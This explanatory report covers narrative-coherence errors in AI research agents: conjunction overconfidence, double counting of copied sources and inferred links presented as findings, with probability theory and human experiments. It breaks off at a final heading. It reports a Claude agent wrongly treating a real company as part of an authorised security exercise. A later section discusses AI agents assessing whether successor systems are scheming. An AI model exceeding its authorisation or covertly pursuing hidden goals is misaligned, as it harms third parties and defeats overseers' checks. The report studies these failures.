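# Narrative-coherence errors in web-searching AI research agents

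## What research agents do and how a coherent story can mislead them

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches the web, reads what it finds and decides what to look up next, then writes an answer or a cited report. A language model is a program that has learned how writing tends to continue from a very large body of text, so when given a question, it continues with an answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described agents in general as models "autonomously using tools in a loop" in an article that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in 2025. A research agent's tools are mainly a search engine and a way to open web pages.

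Several companies sell agents of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised a report "at the level of a research analyst" after 5 to 30 minutes of work. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues call such agents "a new dominant interface between users and information". Users see an agent's conclusions and citations, but usually not the reading that led to them.

When people piece together an account from scattered reports, they sometimes think it is well supported because its parts fit together or because many sources repeat it, even though the evidence is weak or comes from a single origin. Psychologists have long studied this mistake, and researchers have looked for it in believers in conspiracy theories, among others. Whether research agents make the same mistake is a newer question, and the evidence is mixed. Interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of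 how an agent works, because the mistake can enter at several points.

### From question to cited report

Retrieval-augmented generation, which is older and simpler than a research agent, gives a language model retrieved documents to read before it answers, usually in one step. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, contrasts this fixed procedure with the flexible procedure of a research agent, which breaks a question into smaller ones, keeps a working memory and changes its plan as results come in.

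Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*. The agent begins with the user's question and an empty record of findings. It writes a search query, and the search engine returns documents and snippets. These are typically too much to keep, so the agent condenses them into notes. It then reasons over the notes, updates its record, and either writes another query or stops. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, describe much the same process for Google's agent, which reads its results, looks for gaps in its information, and searches again. According to the documentation for Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the user can also choose to review and amend the research plan at the start.

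A research agent needs very few tools. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, define an agent that can only search the web, fetch a page or stop. A search returns only a title, an address and a short snippet for each result, so the agent has to fetch a page to read its full text. Some agents skip this step and work from snippets, which Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. A snippet may well leave out the line that credits a news agency or a press office.

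Agents can also lose information when they condense pages into notes. Zhai and colleagues represent the record of findings mathematically as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each finding that the evidence so far supports. They chose this form to measure how much repeated runs of one agent differ, and real notes hold more. But real notes can still omit what this record omits, such as whether a finding rests on an audit or a rumour, and whether it has one origin or five. What enters the record early also matters, because random variation in the early steps was among the largest causes of difference between final reports.

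Larger systems divide the work among agents, so information is condensed more times between the web page and the report. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an orchestrator assigns tasks, reader agents extract information, an aggregator merges the extracts into a "mini-report", and a writer composes the long report. A writer that works only from mini-reports never sees the original pages. Designers can guard against this loss by having agents record their sources. Anthropic's system, as Shi and colleagues describe it, uses one or two worker agents for a simple lookup and ten or more for a broad question, and the workers log where their evidence came from in a shared ledger.

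Much of an agent's behavior comes from written instructions. The instructions in *DAGent* (2026) require the agent to keep a "Fact Sheet" of key facts with their sources, to search again wherever the evidence is weak, and to "assume a discoverable answer exists". That assumption is a sensible guard against giving up too soon, but it is less sensible when the web holds no answer, because the agent is still instructed to find one and has only fragments to build it from.

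The rest comes from training, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. OpenAI and Google both trained their agents this way. Chen and colleagues describe the ingredients as a set of questions, a searchable collection of pages and "verifiers" that score the answers. A single attempt often takes hundreds of searches. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, a lucky guess stated confidently scores as well as a careful finding.

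### One press release and five pages

Suppose a town councillor asks a research agent why the neighbouring town of Aldmere lost less water from its pipes last year. Aldmere is fictional.

The agent searches for "Aldmere water losses" and opens five pages. All five report that losses fell by 30 per cent in 2025. Four, from a local paper, a trade magazine, a business portal and a news digest, are rewrites of one press release from Aldmere's water company. Their wording differs, and only the local paper mentions the release. The fifth is from the regional regulator, whose inspectors took their own meter readings. The agent notes "30% fall, confirmed by five sources."

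The notes still lack a cause, so the agent searches again. It finds a manufacturer's page announcing the delivery of acoustic leak sensors to the Aldmere company in January 2025. The sensors seem to explain the later fall in leakage, so the agent stops searching and writes its report, with citations whose links all work. The report reads, "In January 2025 the company introduced acoustic sensors, which led it to hidden leaks and cut water losses by 30 per cent. Five independent sources confirm the result."

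No page states that the sensors led anyone to a leak. The sensors may not have been installed yet. The company may have replaced an old main that spring, or a large factory with bad plumbing may have closed. The agent already had an answer, so it did not look for evidence of either.

### Three errors and how they differ from fabrication

The Aldmere report contains three separate errors, and an agent could make any one of them without the others.

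One error is *too much confidence in a detailed conjunction*. The report's account joins three claims: the sensors arrived in January, they led the company to hidden leaks, and losses fell by 30 per cent. The whole account cannot be more probable than its least probable part, and each added detail is one more thing that could be false. Yet the details make the account read like an explanation. In the starkest form of the error, an agent gives 80 per cent to "losses fell by 30 per cent" but 90 per cent to the full story about the sensors. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, which means judging "A and B" more probable than A alone, or than B alone. An agent can also be overconfident without committing the fallacy, for example by giving 80 per cent to the fall in losses and 75 per cent to the full story when the evidence warrants only 30 per cent for the full story.

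*Double counting* is an error about the sources, and it can happen without a story. The bare claim that losses fell by 30 per cent reached the agent from five pages but only two origins, the company and the regulator. The four rewrites show source dependence, meaning that they share an origin, so the second, third and fourth add much less than independent reports would. If the company's press officer mistyped the figure, all four are wrong together. To notice this, the agent needs each page's provenance, meaning where its information came from and which earlier report it copies or relies on. The regulator's page offers corroboration, which is support from evidence gathered independently of the other evidence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, point out that journalists count reprints of a story as one source. The habit is useful in practice, since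 nearly one in five of the 200,000 news articles in the paper's sample could be linked to a near-copy at another outlet. A double-counted claim may be true, as it probably is in Aldmere, but the agent gives it too much weight.

The remaining error is *an inferred link that the agent treats as a finding*. The agent had good sources for a delivery and for a fall in losses, and it concluded that the first caused the second. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, call this "narrative overfitting", in which the agent infers a relationship between true fragments and then accepts it as established. They cite one of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, where a Claude agent concluded that a real company was part of an authorised exercise because the company's name resembled that of the fictional target and its systems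 were reachable from the exercise network. These observations were correct but did not amount to permission.

An inference can be useful if the agent labels it as one. If the agent had written "The sensors may explain the fall, though no source connects them", the councillor would have known what to ask the water company. The error is to present the guess as a finding, and the loop can make that error hard to reverse. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* that an agent can compress misleading content into its intermediate work and reuse it in the report without checking it. An unsupported link in the notes can also steer the search. If the Aldmere agent had then searched for "water savings from acoustic sensors", it would have found success stories from other towns and perhaps counted them as further support. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep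 Research Agent Fails?*, call steps that build on earlier unsupported content "propagation".

These errors differ from fabrication, in which an agent makes a claim that appears in no source and that it did not assemble from sourced facts. The Aldmere report would have contained a fabrication if it had quoted the company's chief engineer praising the sensors and no page contained the quotation. Double counting involves no invention, since the 30 per cent figure is on all five pages. Overconfidence in a conjunction doesn't involve invention either, and can arise even when a good source backs every part. The inferred link comes closest to fabrication, because "the sensors cut the losses" is on no page. But the agent inferred it by joining two claims that pages do contain, and a reader who follows the citations will find both and may well join them in the same way.

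Published categories do not always make this distinction. Zhan and colleagues count as fabrication any claim that the evidence in the agent's record fails to support, which would include the causal link. Yu and colleagues use "synthesis hallucination" for reports in which the agent fills gaps in its evidence with what the model already knew. A high rate of either in an audit therefore doesn't show how much the agent invented and how much it built a story from true parts. The distinction also matters in practice because someone who checks each sentence against its cited page will catch the invented quotation but can miss the double counting, where the fault is in how the pages relate to each other.

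In this report, a "narrative-coherence error" means giving a conclusion more confidence than the evidence warrants because its parts fit together or its sources agree. The term is not established, and researchers who study one kind of these errors often do not cite those who study another.

### Confidence and the two senses of coherence

All three errors end in misplaced confidence, which researchers can detect by measuring calibration. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often its claims are correct. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. Nobody can judge calibration from a single claim, so experiments collect many.

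The Brier score of a prediction is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Because squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily, an agent scores better by reporting its uncertainty than by overstating its confidence. For example, if a type of claim is true 60 per cent of the time, an agent that always answers 0.9 will average 0.33, while one that always answers 0.6 will average 0.24.

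Most research reports express confidence through words such as "confirm" and "established" rather than probabilities, which makes their calibration harder to measure and easier to get wrong. When OpenAI launched its research agent in early 2025, it acknowledged that the agent was weak at conveying uncertainty and might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour.

The word "coherence" causes trouble because it has two meanings. *Narrative coherence* is how well the parts of an account fit together as a story. The Aldmere report has plenty of it, with a device, a discovery and a happy result. *Probabilistic coherence* means that a set of stated probabilities obeys the rules of probability. It was missing when the agent gave 80 per cent to the fall in losses and 90 per cent to the fall plus the sensors, however well the agent's story read. A list of unconnected facts, each with a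 sensible probability, can have probabilistic coherence without narrative coherence. Probabilistic coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a person can hold a consistent set of probabilities that are all too high.

Designers of research agents aim for narrative coherence because people want reports they can follow. Shi and colleagues describe the goal as coherent, structured reports, and they list structural coherence among the evaluation criteria, alongside factual accuracy and verified citations. Pressure to produce smooth accounts gives a system some incentive to gloss over gaps, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

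### The comparison with conspiracy reasoning

A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret plan of a group, and its supporters often defend it by citing how many separate facts it connects and how many people have reported them. The Aldmere report clearly resembles such a theory, but the resemblance is too vague to test unless it is split into three questions.

Experimenters can test whether the kinds of evidence that mislead people also mislead agents, in the same direction and by similar amounts, by giving both comparable tasks. They don't need to know how either reaches its judgements.

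Research agents and people can make similar mistakes for different reasons, though some researchers see a common cause. Sui and colleagues argued in 2024 that the hallucinations of language models, meaning their false or unsupported statements, are confabulations: narrative sense-making that fills gaps in experience. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) proposes testing this by removing a model's internal representations of narrative and seeing whether false continuations become less likely. But notes that dropped the provenance of four pages, an instruction to assume that an answer exists, and training that rewarded a confident finish would be enough to explain the Aldmere report. Conspiracy believers may also have motives, such as distrust or a wish to belong, that don't obviously correspond to anything in the agent loop.

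People can be taught to watch for copied sources and to ask who first reported a claim, and an engineer can put the same advice in an agent's instructions. The engineer can also make the agent's notes record the origin of every claim, have a separate program count the origins, or retrain the model with a check that penalises unjustified certainty. If agents double count copied sources mainly because their notes don't keep track of where claims came from, better notes should help more than any lesson in critical thinking, even if the mistake looks exactly like a human one.

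## The probability theory of agreement and detail

An agent is overconfident when its confidence exceeds what its evidence warrants, so detecting the error requires a way to calculate the warranted confidence. Probability theory provides one if someone can quantify how reliable the sources are and how much they depend on each other. Its rules limit how probable a detailed story can be and determine how much a further report should add to confidence in it.

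### The cost of each added detail

Suppose that 100 towns are in Aldmere's position. Water losses really fell in 80 of them, and in 30 of those 80 the new sensors were the cause. The story "losses fell because of the sensors" is then true in 30 towns. With A for the fall and B for the claim that the sensors caused it:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3

P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A). Since P(B given A) is at most 1, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A), and by the same argument it cannot exceed P(B). The conjunction rule is the general result that a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts.

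Each uncertain link added to a story lowers the probability that the whole story is true. If a story has five independent links and each is 80 per cent likely, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. A reader who checks any one link will probably find it sound, yet the story is about twice as likely to contain an error as to be entirely right. For the whole story to be 80 per cent likely, each link would have to be about 96 per cent likely.

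The links of a good story are rarely independent, and links that support each other make the whole story more likely. Suppose the first of five links is 80 per cent likely, and each later link is 95 per cent likely if the earlier ones are true. The whole story is then 65 per cent likely, compared with 33 per cent if the links were independent and each 80 per cent likely. It is still less likely than the first link alone. Links can also make each other less likely, and five claims that are each 80 per cent likely might never all be true together.

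A detail can make a story more convincing by explaining the rest of it. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) retells a detective story by the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield. Several credible witnesses saw Mr Dunnit commit a murder, but another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The account is now coherent, since every witness honestly reported what they saw. But it also requires one more claim to be true, so the conjunction is less probable than before. Adding the twin makes the testimony less surprising if the story is true, and people can easily mistake this for the testimony making the story more probable.

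Klein and Warfield's argument leaves out the evidence that led the detective to the twin, which has to enter the calculation. Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, makes the point with an animal called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly, and Rick then reports that Tweety is a penguin.

In an invented example, Tweety is one of 100 animals in a shelter: 60 mammals that cannot fly, 38 birds that can, one penguin and one ostrich. Each person makes their report with 90 per cent probability if it is true and 10 per cent if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 16 per cent. After Rick has spoken, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird and a penguin is 43 per cent. The longer story is now much more probable than the shorter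 one was before Rick spoke. Rick's report also raises the probability of the shorter story to 48 per cent, so the conjunction rule still holds.

A detail that has its own evidence can therefore strengthen an account. The causal link in the Aldmere report had no such evidence.

### How independent reports combine

The corresponding rule for sources is easiest to state in odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a claim after a report has come in, which statisticians call the posterior:

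P(true given report) = P(true) × P(report if true) / P(report)

The same formula holds with "false" in place of "true". Dividing one by the other cancels P(report) and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a source has a 65 per cent probability of reporting a claim when it is true and 35 per cent when it is false, the ratio is 65/35, or about 1.86. If the claim had a 50 per cent probability before the report, one report raises that to 65 per cent.

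A second report multiplies the odds again, by how many times likelier that report is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first report exists. Two reports are independent in the relevant sense if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, one doesn't change the probability of the other. Good independent sources still tend to agree, because they are all responding to the same fact. Each independent report multiplies the odds by its full ratio, so six agreeing reports with a ratio of 1.86 each turn even odds into about 41 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

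A website that automatically reprints a report will do so whether the claim is true or false, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. If the six reports are three copies each of two sources, only two ratios count, the odds are about 3.4 to 1, and the posterior probability is 0.78. An agent that treated all six as independent would put the risk of error at 2 per cent when it is 22 per cent. A reprint can carry a little information of its own if the editor checks stories and drops the false ones, because the editor is then acting as a second source.

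Counting copies as separate sources can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose that Aldmere's regulator, with 80 per cent reliability, had reported no fall in losses, while three pages carried the company's press release, with 65 per cent reliability. Starting from even odds, the probability that losses fell is 32 per cent. An agent that counts the three pages separately calculates 62 per cent, and so favours the less reliable source because more sites repeated it.

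### Reports that are partly dependent

Much of what an agent reads is only partly independent, as when two reporters attend the same press conference and write their own accounts. Suppose the spokesman is right 75 per cent of the time, and each reporter independently writes the opposite of what he said 20 per cent of the time. If a claim starts at even odds, one account supporting it raises its probability to 65 per cent (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), two raise it to 72 per cent and three to 74. Further accounts cannot raise it above 75 per cent, because they all rely on the same spokesman.

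The second account makes it less likely that the first reporter misheard, but it cannot show that the spokesman was right. A verbatim copy of the first account doesn't even make mishearing less likely, since it would repeat any mistake.

To test language models, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact posteriors for two sources that each make three reports, with every report 65 per cent reliable. They varied the correlation between the correctness of one source's reports. Three agreeing reports from one source were equivalent to 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and exactly 1 at a correlation of 1. If all six reports agree, the posterior falls from 0.98 to 0.89, 0.83 and 0.78 across the same correlations. Counting each source once therefore gives the right answer for verbatim copies but discards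 evidence in every other case.

A general formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They considered sources that each give a numerical estimate, such as the percentage fall in leakage, with normally distributed errors. Let every error have the same variance, σ², and let every pair of errors have the same correlation, ρ (rho). The variance of the average of k estimates is then:

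σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the k dependent ones are worth:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between errors | 5 sources are worth | 10 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
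| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of only 0.1, too small to notice from reading a handful of pages, a hundred sources are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

For claims that are simply true or false, the formula is only approximate. For three reports it gives 1.88 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, somewhat above the exact values that Shao and colleagues found. It also assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated. Aldmere's pages came in two groups, so it makes sense to count within each group and add the results, which gives one for the four rewrites and one for the regulator. Software can easily do this sum once it has the correlations, but those are harder to find because publishers seldom disclose what their pages share with others.

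Unrecognised dependence can make extra information harmful, although someone who combines evidence correctly never does worse, on average, for having more of it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled a person, such as a doctor, who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of her own knowledge although both draw on some of the same evidence. With little overlap, the recommendation helped. With moderate overlap, a weak AI made her decisions worse and only a sufficiently capable one improved them. With heavy overlap, letting either the doctor or the AI decide alone was always better. A councillor who has already read the Aldmere press release runs the same risk when reading the agent's report.

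### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement still has some value. Philosophers have argued for decades about how far coherence among beliefs can justify them. They use "coherence" to mean something close to narrative coherence, though many measure it with probabilities.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made the classic argument in 1946 that "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" can make that story highly probable, because a false witness could have told so many others. Suppose that one of 100 suspects is guilty. Each witness has a 20 per cent chance of having seen the culprit, and otherwise names a suspect at random. After one accusation, the probability that the accused is guilty is 21 per cent. A second witness who independently names the same person raises it to 87 per cent, and a third raises it to 99 per cent. If the later witnesses only repeat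 what the first told them, the probability stays at 21 per cent.

Lewis thought that each witness needed some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough independent agreement would force the conclusion that the witnesses were telling the truth, even if none had any credibility alone. In the standard probabilistic treatment, Lewis was right. If no witness saw anything, each is as likely to name the accused when he is innocent as when he is guilty. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the accused is guilty stays at 1 per cent however many witnesses name him. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Huemer has since changed his mind and proposed a different definition of independence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the usual one, which underlies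 much work in philosophy and computer science.

Agreement can thus increase credibility only when the individual sources already have some. Five bloggers who guess independently are no better than one, so an agent that finds five websites in agreement needs to know both that they did not copy each other and that each had some way of finding out whether the claim was true.

### Whether a more coherent account is more probable

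The more coherent of two accounts is not necessarily the more probable, even when the sources are independent and partly credible. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) proved in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that no coherence ranking based only on the probabilities of the claims can guarantee that the more coherent account is more probable.

The proof compares two sets of three claims, with each claim coming from its own source. In both sets, the prior probability that all three claims are true is 5 per cent. The sets differ in how the other 95 per cent is spread over the cases where one or more claims are false. The sources are all equally reliable. A reliability of 0.9 means that a source is a tenth as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true, and 0.5 means half as likely.

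| | One claim false (prior) | Two false (prior) | All three false (prior) | All true, after reports of reliability 0.9 | All true, after reports of reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Good sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main risk with them is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in set A. Poor sources may well make two mistakes, and the chance of two false claims is much higher in set B. Set B is therefore more likely to be true when the sources are good, and set A when they are poor, so neither can be ranked as more coherent if the more coherent set should always be the more likely one. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that we should give up the assumption that any two accounts can be ranked by coherence.

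Olsson reached a similar conclusion by another route, using two witnesses who say the same thing and whose reliability is uncertain. They might agree on one of 100 suspects, or on one of only two. Tomoji Shogenji's popular measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if they were unrelated. The agreement scores 100 in the larger case and 2 in the smaller. If there is a 20 per cent chance that each witness saw the culprit, the accused is 87 per cent likely to be guilty in the larger case and 69 per cent in the smaller. If that chance is only 1 per cent, the figures are 4 and 51 per cent. Witnesses are unlikely to agree on one name in a hundred by luck, so their agreement is evidence that they are reliable, but the accused also starts with a much lower probability of guilt. Any measure that scores the two cases differently will therefore rank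 them wrongly for some witnesses.

These theorems rule out a guarantee, but higher coherence could still go with higher probability most of the time. Staffan Angere's simulations found that it did in most cases, for almost all the established measures. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) tested whether coherence could distinguish wholly true sets of claims from sets containing a falsehood. They generated random sets of two to seven claims and required a true piece of evidence to support each claim. All four measures they tried beat chance, but on average they were closer to chance than to perfect discrimination. Much depends on the evidence requirement, since fairy tales, as Hartmann and Trpin point out, are also highly coherent.

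A reviewer of Olsson's book *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised a different objection, that coherence may include explanatory connections that can't be measured using only the probabilities of the claims. That may well be right, and the Aldmere story certainly appeals because of what it explains. But we would need a further argument to show that explanatory coherence is any better as a guide to the truth.

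The kind of error in the evidence matters too. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulated learners who estimated how rain, a sprinkler and wet grass were related. Some learners accepted all the evidence they received, while others rejected any batch that made their beliefs less coherent. When chance corrupted more than about a quarter of the observations and the learners began with fairly accurate beliefs, the rejecting strategy kept them closer to the truth. When part of the evidence came from a consistently slanted source, the strategy almost always hurt. In one such run, a learner using it moved away from the truth while a learner who accepted all the evidence moved toward it.

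Trpin and Justin give historical parallels for both outcomes. Physicists were right to distrust the 2011 measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light, which came from a faulty cable connection. But they were slow to correct Robert Millikan's 1913 figure for the charge of the electron because they distrusted better measurements that disagreed with it. A press release that reaches an agent through four websites is much more like the slanted source than like random noise. An agent that drops whatever does not fit its notes is therefore using the strategy where it works worst.

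### Many papers with one shared assumption

Sources that don't copy each other can still be dependent if they all make the same assumption. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could have grave consequences when AI agents do research on AI safety. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next is safe to deploy. In particular, the research has to show that the new system is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

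They imagine that the agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the new system is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may rely on one theory of how such systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail together. The combined assessment can be badly overconfident even if every paper is correct about its own result and uncertainty.

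Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that a safe system produces a reassuring paper 80 per cent of the time. An unsafe system does so 40 per cent of the time if the shared theory is right and 80 per cent of the time if it is wrong. The theory has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. One reassuring paper then correctly raises the probability that the system is safe from 50 to about 63 per cent. Multiplying ten such papers as if they were independent gives 99.4 per cent. The right answer is 83 per cent, because if the system is unsafe and the theory is wrong, ten reassuring papers are as likely as they would be from a safe system. Ninety more reassuring papers based on the same theory would leave the probability at 83 per cent.

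Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources: agents share training data and weights, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and concepts. Some links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are harder to see, and a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Human research has the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when near-identical agents write most of the papers and produce them in large numbers. They don't measure how correlated AI-written papers are, so the size of the danger is unknown.

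Having an agent pick out a few key papers would make the dependence simpler to model, but the safety assessment would then rest on that agent's judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that engineers use to map the dependence between pieces of safety evidence. These diagrams help only with the shared assumptions that someone has thought to include.

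## Experiments on people with stories, conspiracy beliefs and repeated testimony

### Details that fit

Most people accept the conjunction rule in the abstract, but they often break it when a detail fits what they have just read. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda to students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and an active feminist.

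Under the conjunction rule, the longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one, yet 89 per cent of 88 students with no statistical training ranked it higher, as did 85 per cent of 32 doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well Linda matches a stereotype and use that in place of a probability. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

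Doctors did no better in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank the likely symptoms of patients in problems such as one about a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Most rated the two symptoms together as more likely than paralysis alone, and the error rate averaged 91 per cent across five such problems.

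A causal link can have the same effect as a stereotype. In another problem, Mr F. was a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Age helps to explain the heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29 per cent.

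These participants saw the shorter and longer claims side by side. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman instead gave each claim to a different group of professionals. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. This design is closer to a research agent's situation, because an agent usually writes one account without rating a shorter version beside it. Tversky and Kahneman warned that a lawyer who guesses at a motive "may strengthen a case by improving its coherence", although the guess can only make the case less probable.

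The added detail doesn't need to be very likely to mislead people. The review chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes an experiment about O., who has a degree in violin performance. Participants had to pick the most probable of three claims: O. is an expert mountaineer, O. is an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or O. is an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. People generally thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, but 83 per cent of those who wrongly picked a conjunction picked the one with the lessons. The degree is evidence for music lessons but not for owning an umbrella, so people seem to respond to how strongly the evidence supports a detail, even if the detail is still fairly improbable. The Aldmere sensors were this kind of detail, because a fall in leakage is evidence for them but doesn't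 make them the likely cause.

### Whether people misread the question

Critics have long argued that participants in these experiments reasonably interpret the question differently than the experimenters intended. They may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. They may also read "probable" as "plausible", or not take "and" to require that both claims be true.

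Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, studied how people interpret the word "probable" in the Linda problem. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the error. The students then had to explain "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Hertwig and Gigerenzer reasoned that people assume the sketch of Linda must be relevant, so they choose a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant. In a second experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each category, which gave the sketch a use. The error rate fell from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among students who thought aloud. When the researchers asked another 20 students how many women like Linda fitted each description, none made the error.

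Tversky and Kahneman had also found that counting reduced the error. On the heart-attack question, 65 per cent of students made the error when asked for percentages, 25 per cent when asked for numbers out of 100 men, and 11 per cent when asked for those numbers and also how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting made it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought it removed the ambiguity of "probable".

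A large replication suggests that asking for counts doesn't remove the stereotype's effect. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, recruited 1,032 Americans online and gave each of them only one of the descriptions. Out of 100 people like Linda, participants guessed on average that 9.9 were "bank tellers" but 18.8 were "bank tellers and feminists". The average was 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to misread as "bank tellers or feminists". Counts may therefore help mainly when people can compare the two groups. The study also tested a bohemian character called James, using "Republicans" and "Republicans and artists" as the groups. The error didn't appear for James, so a single vignette is a poor guide to how common it is.

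Other experiments avoided the disputed words. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours appeared in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the front, which made the sequence look more like the die but less likely to appear. Among 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence. *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, by Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, also used bets, worded to prevent misreadings of both the single claim and the "and", and still found frequent violations of the conjunction rule. *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (Tentori and Crupi, 2011) repeated a check that critics had devised for how participants understood "and", and its results contradicted the critics' own.

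Misreading therefore accounts for some of the errors. According to the review chapter, the original rates were somewhat inflated, but the error still affects more than half of judgements when the wording is careful and the scenario is suitable.

### The same evidence in story order

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1988), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested the effect of a story more directly. Their mock jurors heard evidence from a murder trial and gave a verdict. The evidence was always the same, but its order varied. Each side's evidence came either in story order, which followed the events as they had happened, or in witness order, which followed the trial. The percentages of jurors who chose a guilty verdict were:

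| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59 | 78 |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31 | 63 |

The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's evidence was arranged as a story than when only the defence's was. The correct verdict is unknown, but the order of the evidence alone hardly justifies such a gap. The rates were similar when both sides used the same order, so the advantage came from having a story when the other side did not.

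Story order may persuade people partly by helping them understand and remember the evidence. A juror who loses track of the defence's scattered points will give them too little weight, even without a liking for stories. Either way, how easily people could follow an account affected how much they believed it. A company's web page that sets out causes and effects in sequence could have the same advantage over a regulator's tables.

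### One source heard several times

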